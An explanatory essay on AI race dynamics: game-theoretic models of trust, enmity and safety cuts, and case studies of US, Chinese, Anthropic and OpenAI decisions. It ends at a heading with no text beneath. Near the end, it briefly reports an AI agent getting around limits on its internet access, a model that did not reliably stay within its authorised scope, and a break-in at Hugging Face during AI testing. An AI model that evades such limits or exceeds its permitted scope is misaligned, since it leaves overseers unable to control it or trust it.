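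But Katzke and Futerman also give an example that makes restraint look much harder. In it, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if America does not. It considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control. They conclude that the United States would go ahead, even though it knows it is risking human survival. This is still a stag hunt, because the United States would most like nobody to build superintelligence. With these payoffs, however, it would have to be 90% sure of China's restraint to hold back, and it is only 80% sure. Knowing that states are in a stag hunt is therefore not very reassuring by itself.

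Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask how bad a catastrophe would have to be for a moratorium on superintelligence to be in each state's own interest. In older models, states choose how careful to be, but here each state either races or pauses. Drawing on expert surveys, Roussel and colleagues assume that a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe that ruins both sides. In their model, a state that pauses cannot cause this catastrophe but can still develop superintelligence first, so the moratorium is closer to slow, careful development than to a ban.

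In the model, whether trust matters depends on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good it would be to win safely. When two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, both states race regardless of trust if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If it is more than about 8.9 times as bad, each pauses even if the other races. Trust affects the decision only between these two values. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, the range moves down to between 0.8 and 5.9.

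Roussel and colleagues also describe a world they call Subversion, where a state with a large lead is willing to pause but the follower races to catch up. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both states did the same thing. By the same formulas, the leader should pause whatever the follower does once a catastrophe is about 1.4 times as bad as winning is good, but the follower should keep racing until that ratio reaches about 3.6. Between those values, the problem is the follower's incentive to race, and a leader that trusted it to pause would be wrong. This could apply to the United States and China, which has much less compute, although nobody knows how to convert a lead in compute into a probability of winning.

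### What if leaders doubt the danger or want to win above all?

These arguments work only if the people in charge see the payoffs in roughly the same way. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a government that took the danger seriously would also realise that falling months behind could mean falling behind forever. He expected any arms control deal to be very unstable. The writer Hunter Ash argued that holding back is too dangerous for states unless the chance of doom is well above 50%, because a state that loses the race has no way to retaliate.

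*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, responds to Ash with its own model. In this model, the race becomes a stag hunt once the chance of doom passes a threshold. That threshold is 50% only if doom is exactly as bad as winning is good. It falls to 10% if doom is nine times as bad, and to 1% if doom is 99 times as bad. It does not depend on how bad losing the race would be.

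This is correct, but cooperation still requires a lot of trust near the crossover point. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% chance of doom gives a trust threshold of 100%, so each state would need to be certain that the other will cooperate. The threshold falls to about 63% at a 15% chance of doom and about 44% at a 20% chance. These figures use the post's assumption that losing is as bad as winning is good. If a state thinks losing is three times as bad as that, the threshold at a 20% chance of doom rises from 44% to about 62%. Enmity makes the trust needed for cooperation harder to reach, though the game remains a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

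Some leaders may not accept that catastrophe is so bad or so likely. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote Trump's view that whoever wins AI wins as a sign that a race narrative has taken hold in the United States. They also cite a congressional commission that recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. Repeated play and the possibility of a first strike make matters worse in his models, and he finds conditions for cooperation only when he adds existential and systemic risks that build up over time.

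Leaders may value victory because they think it would be decisive. Katzke and Futerman reply that a weapon powerful enough to settle the contest between superpowers would be just as powerful if its owner lost control of it. This is a good answer to a leader who has not thought about losing control, but it is less effective against one who has and believes engineers will prevent it. The prospect of power falling into a few hands will not deter every leader either, since some would expect to hold that power.

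Rendall and colleagues rely less on the risk of losing control of AI. They point out that at most one state can win a race, and it may not be the United States. They also expect a race to raise the risk of war, because neither side would know how strong the other was and each would fear that the balance of power was about to shift. A leader who dismisses the risk of losing control still has to take defeat and war seriously. But fear of defeat is also the main reason to race, so this argument against racing works best if the rival is not yet racing. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that the United States should avoid provoking it to do so.

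Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a state should do if its rival is certain to race, because they think no rival's choice is certain. A state that races also makes its opponent more likely to race, so the prediction that a rival will race can be self-fulfilling. In the game, p therefore depends partly on what the rival sees.

Roussel and colleagues concede that there seems to be limited room for a moratorium at present, but argue that leaders are coming to see loss of control as more damaging. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which more than 30,000 people signed, President Biden's executive order on AI safety, the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, and the AI safety institutes that several governments then set up. Most of this evidence is from 2023 and 2024, and Trump revoked the executive order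 in January 2025. A government can also worry more about AI without deciding that the danger outweighs the value of winning, as Trump's refusal to slow down in September 2026 suggests.

The two governments may also disagree about the danger. Abraham and colleagues assume that both states see the same risks and benefits, which they list as a limitation of their model. In the example with a gain of 3 points, suppose one government puts the shared cost at 6 and the other puts it at 2. The first is in a stag hunt and would hold back if it trusted its rival enough, but the second would race regardless. If the first government knows this, its distrust is correct, and it would do better to try to convince its rival of the danger than to seek reassurance.

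### How can a state show that it would hold back?

A government usually can't be sure how its rival sees the payoffs. The political scientist Andrew Kydd analysed this problem in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). In his theory, a trustworthy state has stag hunt preferences and would return cooperation, while an untrustworthy state has prisoner's dilemma preferences and would exploit it. Each government knows its own type but can only guess the other's, so two trustworthy states can still fall into a security dilemma.

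Promises do little to help, because an untrustworthy state would make them too. Kydd's solution is a costly signal, a concession that a trustworthy state is willing to make but an untrustworthy one usually is not. The concession has to be large enough to distinguish the two, but small enough that a trustworthy state will risk the other side taking advantage of it.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival is trustworthy. The rival then makes a concession that every trustworthy state would make, but only one in five untrustworthy states would. The government should now put the chance at 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2), or about 77%. This is not yet the p in the formula, because a trustworthy rival may still race if it distrusts the government. Each government therefore has to reassure the other.

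Kydd gives an example from the end of the Cold War. In December 1988, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut his armed forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. He did not ask the West for cuts in return. A Soviet government that planned to invade Western Europe would have needed those divisions, but one that mainly wanted security could do without them. The cuts therefore gave Western governments a better reason to trust him than his speeches did.

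By the same logic, a country learns little when a rival that is behind in AI calls for restraint. A leading country that delayed a large training run would be more convincing, as long as its rival could see that the delay was real.

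## How does a race lead to less safe AI?

Developers can choose anything between all-out racing and holding back. Most developers in a race still take some precautions, and the danger depends on how many they drop. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this choice.

In the model, several teams, which can stand for companies or countries, compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner then switches on its AI, which works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers never switch theirs on, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level.

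Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, and a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues do not consider teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

### How much safety can the leader afford?

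Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. A team that drops all its precautions gains one point, so a lead of 0.3 is worth as much as lowering the level of precautions, s, by 0.3.

If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can overtake it only with a safety level below s − Δ. By going just below, the follower wins and gets a payoff of almost s − Δ, because that is its chance of avoiding disaster. If it lets the leader win, it gets s × (1 − e). The follower therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

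s × (1 − e) ≥ s − Δ.

Subtracting s from both sides and changing the signs gives e × s ≤ Δ, or

s ≤ Δ / e.

The leader chooses the highest safety level that meets this condition, up to a maximum of 1. If it were more careful, the follower would overtake it, and if it were less careful, it would run a risk for nothing. Armstrong and colleagues state the same formula with a shorter justification. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the leader's safety level:

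| Enmity (e) | Chance of disaster with a lead of 0.3 | Chance of disaster with a lead of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 67% |

When the lead is 0.3, there is also no danger if enmity is 0.3 or less, because the follower would have to give up more safety to win than victory is worth to it.

More teams make this kind of race more dangerous, because the two most capable teams are likely to be closer together. If e = 1 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

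### Where does distrust come in?

The derivation includes enmity between the teams but not distrust, because each team knows the other's capabilities and goals and correctly predicts its choices. Beliefs about the rival still matter, since the leader cuts its safety only if it expects the follower to overtake it otherwise.

That expectation is justified. With a lead of 0.3 and e = 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.6, so the leader gets 0.6 and the follower 0.3. If both kept a promise of complete safety, the leader would get 1 and the follower 0.5, so both would gain. But the follower could get almost 0.7 by breaking its promise and choosing a safety level just below 0.7. The leader would expect this and lower its own safety slightly, the follower would lower its safety a little more, and so on. Armstrong and colleagues describe this as a ratchet that ends only when neither team gains by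 lowering safety further.

Reassurance cannot stop the ratchet, because no level of trust would change what the follower does. A penalty above 0.2 for cheating would stop it, as would reducing e to 0.3.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity (e in their model) by building trust between nations, sharing technology, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. Sharing technology lowers e directly because the loser keeps more of the benefits. Greater confidence in a rival's promises would not lower e.

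### Can knowing more make a race more dangerous?

Armstrong and colleagues' most surprising result is that information about capabilities can increase the danger. They compare the case above, in which both teams know both capabilities, with one in which each team knows only its own, and one in which neither team knows even that. Capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and a maximum, µ. A higher µ means that skill matters more and cutting corners matters less. Their formulas give these average chances of disaster for two teams:

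| Enmity | µ | Teams know neither capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

The race is always safest when neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, because each has an even chance of winning and is reluctant to spoil its victory by taking risks. When each team knows only its own capability (private information), weak teams take more risks. The winner is then risky only if both teams are weak, which becomes rarer as µ grows. When both capabilities are public, two strong teams also take more risks if their capabilities are close. Public information is therefore less safe than private information in both rows with µ = 2, but it can be safer at lower values of µ and e, as the third row shows.

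Rivals in the model can learn about each other's capabilities, but not about each other's intentions or whether they are keeping an agreement, so the result is not an argument against inspections.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, confirm part of the result and limit the rest. They keep Armstrong and colleagues' basic set-up but add luck. The team with the higher score, now a state, usually wins but does not always. If its score is higher by d, its chance of winning is

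1 / (1 + exp(−m × d)),

where m is the decisiveness of the race. With a difference of 0.3, the better state wins 57% of the time if m = 1 and 95% of the time if m = 10. As m grows without limit, luck disappears and the leader's safety level again becomes Δ/e.

Ignorance remains the safest condition in this version. Public information is more dangerous than private information only in a highly decisive race, above about m = 6 in a simulation with e = 0.9 and µ = 1.44. Below that value, a state that sees it is far behind gives up, and this benefit outweighs the danger from states that see they are close. Even in a perfectly decisive race, the difference can be negligible. For the same e and µ, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of about 49% with either public or private information.

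Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with two examples from the history of nuclear weapons. In 1957, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The Americans built missiles quickly, and by 1961 they had 40 to the Soviets' 4. If the true numbers had been public, the United States might have seen less reason to hurry. Secrecy had the opposite effect in the case of South Africa, which built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990 without any rival racing to match it.

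These cases fit the model, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations, and a different selection might fit less well. The missile race is also an imperfect example of lost safety, because their evidence is mostly about how many missiles each side built. They also note that the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. Fear of Germany cannot explain those risks, though fear of another rival might.

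Armstrong and colleagues also assume that a loser's carelessness is harmless. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, the loser's tests can cause a disaster too. States then become less careful, since each one's precautions protect against only part of the danger. This version is probably more realistic, because real AI tests can go wrong long before anyone wins, as one did in the break-in at Hugging Face.

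### Are close races more dangerous than lopsided ones?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public information, a larger lead always makes the race safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), finds that a larger lead can fail to make the race safer when the follower is desperate and still has a chance of winning.

In their model, two states learn about a dangerous technology over time, and knowledge has three levels. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. The most powerful version carries the greatest risk of disaster, except at the third level, where there is no risk. Winning is worth 0, losing −e and a disaster −1.

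A state on the first level can deploy only a version it barely understands. If it catches up with a rival on the second level, it can achieve the same performance more safely. So a follower may take risks while it is behind and become more careful once it catches up.

Whether it gambles depends on enmity multiplied by the chance that an attempt with the weaker technology settles the race, by victory or disaster. Under certain conditions on the risks and the speed of progress, Stafford and colleagues prove the following:

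- If the product is low, nobody deploys early and there is no danger.
- If it is in a middle range, the follower waits until it has caught up, so a tie is more dangerous than a gap.
- If it is high, the follower gambles, so a gap is more dangerous than a tie.

In one example, a cautious attempt has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, and nobody deploys early if enmity multiplied by the chance of settling the race is 2% or less. An enmity of 0.2 and a 10% chance of settling the race would just meet this condition.

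The two models differ because of what the follower can do. In Armstrong and colleagues' version with public information, the follower never wins and can only force the leader to hurry. In Stafford and colleagues' model, the follower can win or cause a disaster while trying. A policy that slows a rival, such as a limit on chip exports, could therefore make the race safer if the rival lost any realistic chance of winning, but more dangerous if the rival fell behind and could still gamble on winning. Stafford and colleagues warn against choosing such policies based on their model alone, and think reducing enmity may be a better approach.

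They also find that safety research can backfire. In an example with e = 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of disaster. Between 17% and 20%, the follower waits. Above 20%, the leader waits too, at least until the follower catches up. An improvement that reduces the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore tempt both states to deploy at once and could raise the overall danger. Further improvements would reduce the overall danger again.

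Distrust plays a small but important role in this model. For some middle values, a state avoids its riskiest option only if it expects its rival to do the same, so the same technology and enmity can lead to a good or bad outcome. Stafford and colleagues report the least dangerous outcome, so states that expect the worst of each other could do considerably worse than in the paper's figures.

### What if rivals can slow down and watch each other?

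In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its safety level once. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, published in September 2026 by the economists Fudenberg and Koh, models competitors that can speed up or slow down at any time and react to what they see. Fudenberg and Koh write about two profit-maximising firms, but they think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

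Each firm chooses how fast to develop AI, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety research advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk of disaster while the more advanced firm is at or below the level that safety research has reached. Once that firm passes this level, a disaster can happen at any moment and end both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own progress and shrink at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β.

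In the simplest version, a disaster arrives at a constant rate λ whenever AI is ahead of safety research. The outcome then depends on two cutoffs:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), firms cannot sustain a joint slowdown to the speed of safety research.
- If λ is between that value and (1 − g)α, they may both race or both slow down, and either pattern can sustain itself.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, slowing down can sustain itself, but racing whatever the other does cannot.

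With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Suppose λ is 0.9 and firms discount future profits at a rate of 3. Two firms that are level with each other and with safety research each get 0.40 times their current profit if both slow down, and 0.345 times if both race. But a firm with a small lead gets only 0.340 times its current profit if it slows down while its rival keeps racing, so it does better by racing too.

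This is a stag hunt, so distrust alone can cause the race. Outside the middle range, expectations matter much less, because the danger is either too low to restrain anyone or high enough to make a leader slow down even if a rival races.

In this model, stronger rivalry can unexpectedly help firms sustain a slowdown, because racing together brings each firm less when a rival's progress hurts more. If β rises from 1 to 1.5, the lower cutoff falls from 0.5 to 0.25, so a slowdown can hold at a lower level of danger. In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Stafford and colleagues, by contrast, higher enmity never makes a race safer. Faster safety research also makes a slowdown easier to sustain in the present model, because firms give up less speed by keeping pace with it. With g = 0.9 and β back at 1, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2.

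Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm's new capabilities stay hidden until it deploys them. A firm that secretly races during the delay before deployment can build a lead before its rival reacts. In the middle range, firms can therefore sustain a slowdown only if the delay is short enough. An outside evaluator working within each company could help by revealing progress earlier. Information makes this race safer because firms can respond to each other's progress. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, a team that learns its rival is close can respond only by cutting its own precautions.

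A government that slows its own companies also has to consider that a follower may keep going. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that is six months behind and initially gets about 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, those ideas run out as the gap closes, so the follower takes 12 months to catch up, or 4.4 months if it has as much compute as the leader.

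Gan also finds that some domestic safety rules can lower risk at home while raising it for the world. For example, a monthly limit on risk slows the leader mainly at the end, when systems are most capable, and gives a less careful follower time to catch up. This result depends on assumptions about the follower's speed and safety research, and Gan presents the numbers as a scenario rather than an estimate.

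Unsafe AI can also come from careless use, even if developers do not hurry their research. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that the cost of automating work falls quickly, while the cost of checking the results falls much less because people have limited time and expertise. Companies therefore have an incentive to use AI systems without properly checking their work, since they keep the profits while others bear much of the risk. Competition adds to the pressure, but a company with no foreign rival would have the same incentive as long as it did not pay for the harm. Trust between governments would do little to change this, but making companies liable for the damage could help.

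### What happens when people play out an AI race?

Role-play exercises include the persuasion, confusion and bad temper that models leave out. The best-known one on AI races is Intelligence Rising, in which players act as governments, including China's, and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, and try to develop radically transformative AI. Researchers from Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State University designed it to let decision-makers test their assumptions. *Intelligence Rising*, a web page by CSER, the Cambridge centre involved in the project, describes five versions, from an educational board game to a free-form exercise for AI researchers and senior decision-makers.

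Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020), in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role-Play*, reported preliminary findings from more than 30 events held during the first two years of development, each with 3 to 70 participants. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (2025) covers 43 games played between 2020 and 2024 and draws on an independent expert's structured interviews with the three lead facilitators. It concludes that races were destabilising, that international cooperation was crucial for avoiding catastrophe, and that players had difficulty reconciling the interests of companies and countries.

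Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) overstated the evidence when it reported that the project validated growing alarm about runaway competition. The designers decided which actions the players could take and how likely a disaster was, so the results may reflect the designers' own beliefs. Players also know they are playing a game about an AI race, and they don't risk losing a real war or election when they gamble. The lessons come from three facilitators' recollections of 43 games they ran themselves, which is weaker evidence than a comparison of groups that played under different rules.

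The games could provide better evidence if organisers randomly assigned some groups to play with a hotline, public capabilities or a smaller prize for finishing first, and then counted how often each group dropped its precautions. For now, the games are more useful for discovering moves that a modeller has overlooked than for estimating how often states would make them.

### Which assumptions matter most?

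Armstrong and colleagues assume that each unit of safety reduces performance by one unit. If it reduces performance by only k units, the leader can maintain a safety level of Δ / (k × e). With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, halving k from 1 to 0.5 reduces the chance of disaster from 70% to 40%, just as halving enmity does. If safety did not reduce performance at all, even bitter enemies would have no reason to cut it.

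Some precautions probably set a developer back more than others. A model that reliably follows instructions is safer in some ways and also sells better, while months of testing delay a release and bring the developer little. Gan assumes that a laboratory at full speed spends 5% of its compute on safety research, and that raising this to 20% would make safety knowledge grow one and a half times as fast. Spending more compute on safety slows a developer less than a pause does. Competition probably puts the most pressure on developers to skip precautions that take a lot of time and do little for the product.

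The danger in these models also depends on how much the winner takes. If the loser in Armstrong and colleagues' model keeps 70% of the value of winning, e is 0.3 and a lead of 0.3 removes the danger. If the loser keeps nothing, e is 1 and the same lead leaves a 70% chance of disaster. Leaders who believe that the first country to build very powerful AI will dominate the rest are in effect setting e close to 1, and they will accept large risks even if that belief is false.

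Copying does not always make a race safer. It lowers e by making coming first worth less, but it also lowers Δ by making it easier to stay close behind. If copying halves both, Δ/e is unchanged and the race is as dangerous as before.

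## Have governments and companies taken more risk because of foreign rivals?

Models of races can't show whether a foreign rival has ever led a state or developer to drop or weaken a precaution. Finding out requires examining each such decision closely.

A foreign rival was the cause of a risky decision if nobody would have made the decision without that rival. The rival was a contributing cause if it made the decision more likely or more drastic, and only the stated reason if the same people would have done the same thing anyway. The decision's timing and the decision-makers' private remarks help distinguish these cases.

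### Two American responses to the same rival

Officials under both Joe Biden and Donald Trump feared that China would overtake the United States in AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts a January 2025 Axios report that every background conversation its reporters had with Biden's senior staff came back to China. According to a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), the staff also worried about ethics, misinformation and jobs, but said in private that they calculated "every risk" to keep China from getting there first. This is good evidence for claim (b), that governments fear a rival's AI more than AI itself, because the officials had less to gain from saying so in private than in public.

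Biden's government responded by restricting China's access to advanced chips rather than by relaxing the rules at home, and in October 2023 Biden ordered the developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said that R1, a new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, showed that Trump was right, because the order "hamstrung" American companies without regard to whether China would do the same. China was probably little more than the stated reason for the repeal, because DeepSeek released R1 on the same day that Trump revoked the order, and the Republican platform had promised the repeal six months earlier on the grounds that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas.

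In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan called *Winning the Race*. According to Transformer, its first line describes a race for "global dominance in AI", and its measures include removing regulatory barriers, discouraging state AI laws, building data centres faster and buying more AI for the government, especially the military. The plan also includes some safety measures, including research on understanding and controlling AI and government tests of frontier models for national security risks.

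The plan has less to do with fear of China than its title suggests. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that the United States has to move as fast as possible because China would cheat on any agreement. They complain that the plan mentions China only twice, and never in a way that suggests concern about Beijing's political goals. Sacks has defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", which is as much a commercial goal as a military one. Rivalry with China probably contributed to the plan, but the administration disliked regulation and wanted to sell American technology, so it had reason to write most of the plan anyway.

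Trump went further in December 2025, when he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked Sacks to prepare a single federal law to replace them, according to Lautier's *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*. Eleven months later, he made his remark about guardrails and "a deep second position" on CBS's *60 Minutes*. He also said he would work with Democrats on safeguards, although *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) notes that he had previously preferred to let technology companies police themselves.

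Interviewer Ross Douthat reminded Trump that some AI executives put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10%. Trump answered that China would have the technology anyway, and that the risk was not as real as people claimed and could be managed. Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* reports that in September he had called the idea of AI taking over the world a "hoax" and suggested that China might be among those who benefit from criticism of AI.

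Claim (b) is clearly true of Trump, but partly because he thinks the danger from AI itself is small. His remark that China will have AI anyway expresses distrust, since he expects no restraint from Beijing. Because he doubts the danger and sees a large prize in winning, he faces a prisoner's dilemma, which trust alone cannot end. He has cited foreign rivalry for years as a reason to resist strict rules, so it is fairly certain that rivalry contributes to his resistance. It is much less certain that he would accept strict rules if China did.

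### The American military accepts "imperfect alignment"

The clearest case of a government accepting more risk comes from the American armed forces. On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, who runs the defence department (renamed the Department of War in 2025), told its senior leaders in a memorandum on AI strategy to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). Imperfectly aligned AI does not fully do what people intend.

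Hegseth also gave specific orders:

- The armed forces should be able to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release, and this should be a primary criterion for buying them.
- Project leaders should measure how quickly they deploy AI, for monthly reports to the deputy secretary.
- A "Barrier Removal Board" should meet every month, with the power to waive any requirement that is not in a statute.

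Hegseth listed testing and certification policies among the "blockers" that officials should eliminate if they hinder rapid experimentation and deployment. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* confirms that he set up a team with the power to waive requirements. There is no public list of the requirements it has waived. Thirty days would leave little time to find faults in a new model.

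In the memorandum, Hegseth refers to "adversaries" and "the enemy" but never mentions China. He also writes that innovation by American companies fuels the race, and the 30-day target ties the military to those companies' release dates. Even so, it is hard to imagine an army with no potential enemies accepting less reliable AI for the sake of speed. One can therefore be confident that foreign rivalry was a cause of the decision to take more risk. It is unknown how much danger the decision has added.

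Distrust is a less complete explanation. Hegseth believes that the United States already leads in military AI, and he wants "dominance". Someone who wanted only security could use some of that lead for testing, as the leading team does in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Hegseth doesn't discuss what the United States should do if its adversaries held back, so the memorandum provides no evidence that a more trustworthy China would have changed his orders.

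### China refuses to slow down but regulates

Beijing has also rejected proposals to slow down, as its hostile response to Amodei's essay showed. But China does have guardrails, contrary to Trump's claim. Since August 2023, it has required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a chatbot that could influence public opinion. Since September 2025, it has required them to label AI-generated content. Rules on AI services that imitate human beings took effect in July 2026, and the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable some custom agents because of them.

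Many of these rules protect the Communist Party's control of information as well as protecting the public, and they do much less to prevent people from losing control of AI. But complying takes companies time and money, and the government adopted the rules while Chinese companies were behind their American competitors. Rivalry with the United States did not stop the government from regulating the harms it cared about. When Douthat pointed out that China has the guardrails of a totalitarian state, Trump replied that whatever Xi says is law there. If so, Xi should be able to slow an industry down more easily than an American president could.

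Distrust may explain China's refusal, but so could its position behind the United States in the race. A joint pause would preserve the American lead, so China might reject one even if it were sure that the United States would comply. Dodge and Hochberg argue nearly the opposite, that China favours arms control on AI because it is behind and plans to slow the leader down while secretly speeding up. No such treaty exists to test this prediction, which they base mainly on China's conduct under trade agreements and on past cheating by Germany and the Soviet Union.

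Some evidence suggests that American talk of a race makes safety harder to promote in China. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House released its Action Plan. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at one meeting there said that the plan's first line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This could happen, according to Xiao's *Beyond the AI Race*, because when governments think of AI as a race, they prioritize speed, sharing information becomes politically sensitive, and each side begins to read the other's precautions as strategic moves.

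Claim (c), that distrust makes AI more dangerous, requires this mechanism. But one remark at a conference is not enough to establish how much the mechanism affects Chinese policy, and Xiao gives no example of a Chinese rule that officials weakened or delayed because of the United States. Foreign rivalry probably contributed to China's refusal to slow down, but confidence in this has to be low because little is known about how Chinese leaders make such decisions.

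### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy in which it promised to pause the development of more capable models if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place. On 24 February 2026, it replaced this promise with weaker ones that depend on its competitors. In an appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company says it would delay a "highly capable" model in two situations:

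- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will stop waiting if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

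A model counts as "highly capable" only if it could automate or greatly speed up the work of large, top research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. Anthropic makes no promise to delay if a careless competitor is close behind, which is the situation in which the race models predict the least safety.

The original promise was weaker than it sounded. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version let it do so whenever a competitor was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. But they also think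 the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which one developer's restraint does little good if the others carry on. It argues that if it paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that this has not happened yet, so the new policy prepares for such a situation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one of the company's executives told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

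In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gives three main reasons for the change: tests cannot show clearly whether a model has become dangerous, the political climate is hostile to regulation, and no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. The announcement does not mention China, which is informative because the company is usually willing to discuss the subject. Amodei has warned that China could surpass the United States economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first, and the company could easily have blamed China in February.

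Foreign rivalry still mattered indirectly. Anthropic says the government has shifted its attention towards competitiveness, and fear of China is part of that shift. The strictest security standard Anthropic discusses, which RAND developed, is also meant to stop the most capable state hackers. RAND considers the standard impossible to meet at present and thinks meeting it will probably require help from national security agencies. In a world without hostile states, a company could protect its models from theft much more cheaply, and a promise to pause until they were secure would be easier to keep. Competition between companies was probably the main cause of the change, and foreign rivalry was, less certainly, a contributing one.

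### Companies paused without waiting for China

Six months later, Anthropic and OpenAI, its main American competitor, both paused some of their work. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic reported that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI paused again in September after another agent got around limits on its internet access. Reuters reported that OpenAI then shelved the planned October release of a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

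Neither company waited for a Chinese developer to do the same. These pauses show that foreign rivalry does not make unilateral restraint impossible, but they do not show that it has no effect. They were partial, they followed embarrassing accidents, and a delay of several weeks matters little to a company that believes it is months ahead. OpenAI began to release its next flagship model less than a week after it lifted the hold on its largest training run. A year-long pause with no accident to explain it would better test whether companies can hold back despite foreign rivals.

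Both companies paused without a guarantee that their American competitors would stop, which also suggests that commercial pressure does not make restraint impossible. Competition, whether commercial or foreign, may do more to shorten pauses than to prevent them. Foreign rivalry did not prevent these pauses, and nobody outside the companies can say whether it shortened them.

Calls for restraint, such as Amodei's essay and the employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier*, are weaker evidence, because calling for restraint is much easier than stopping work. They show that some people inside the industry dislike how fast it is moving. According to Financial Express, the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX joined Amodei's call, but an executive can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to slow down first.

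### Is China the reason or the excuse?

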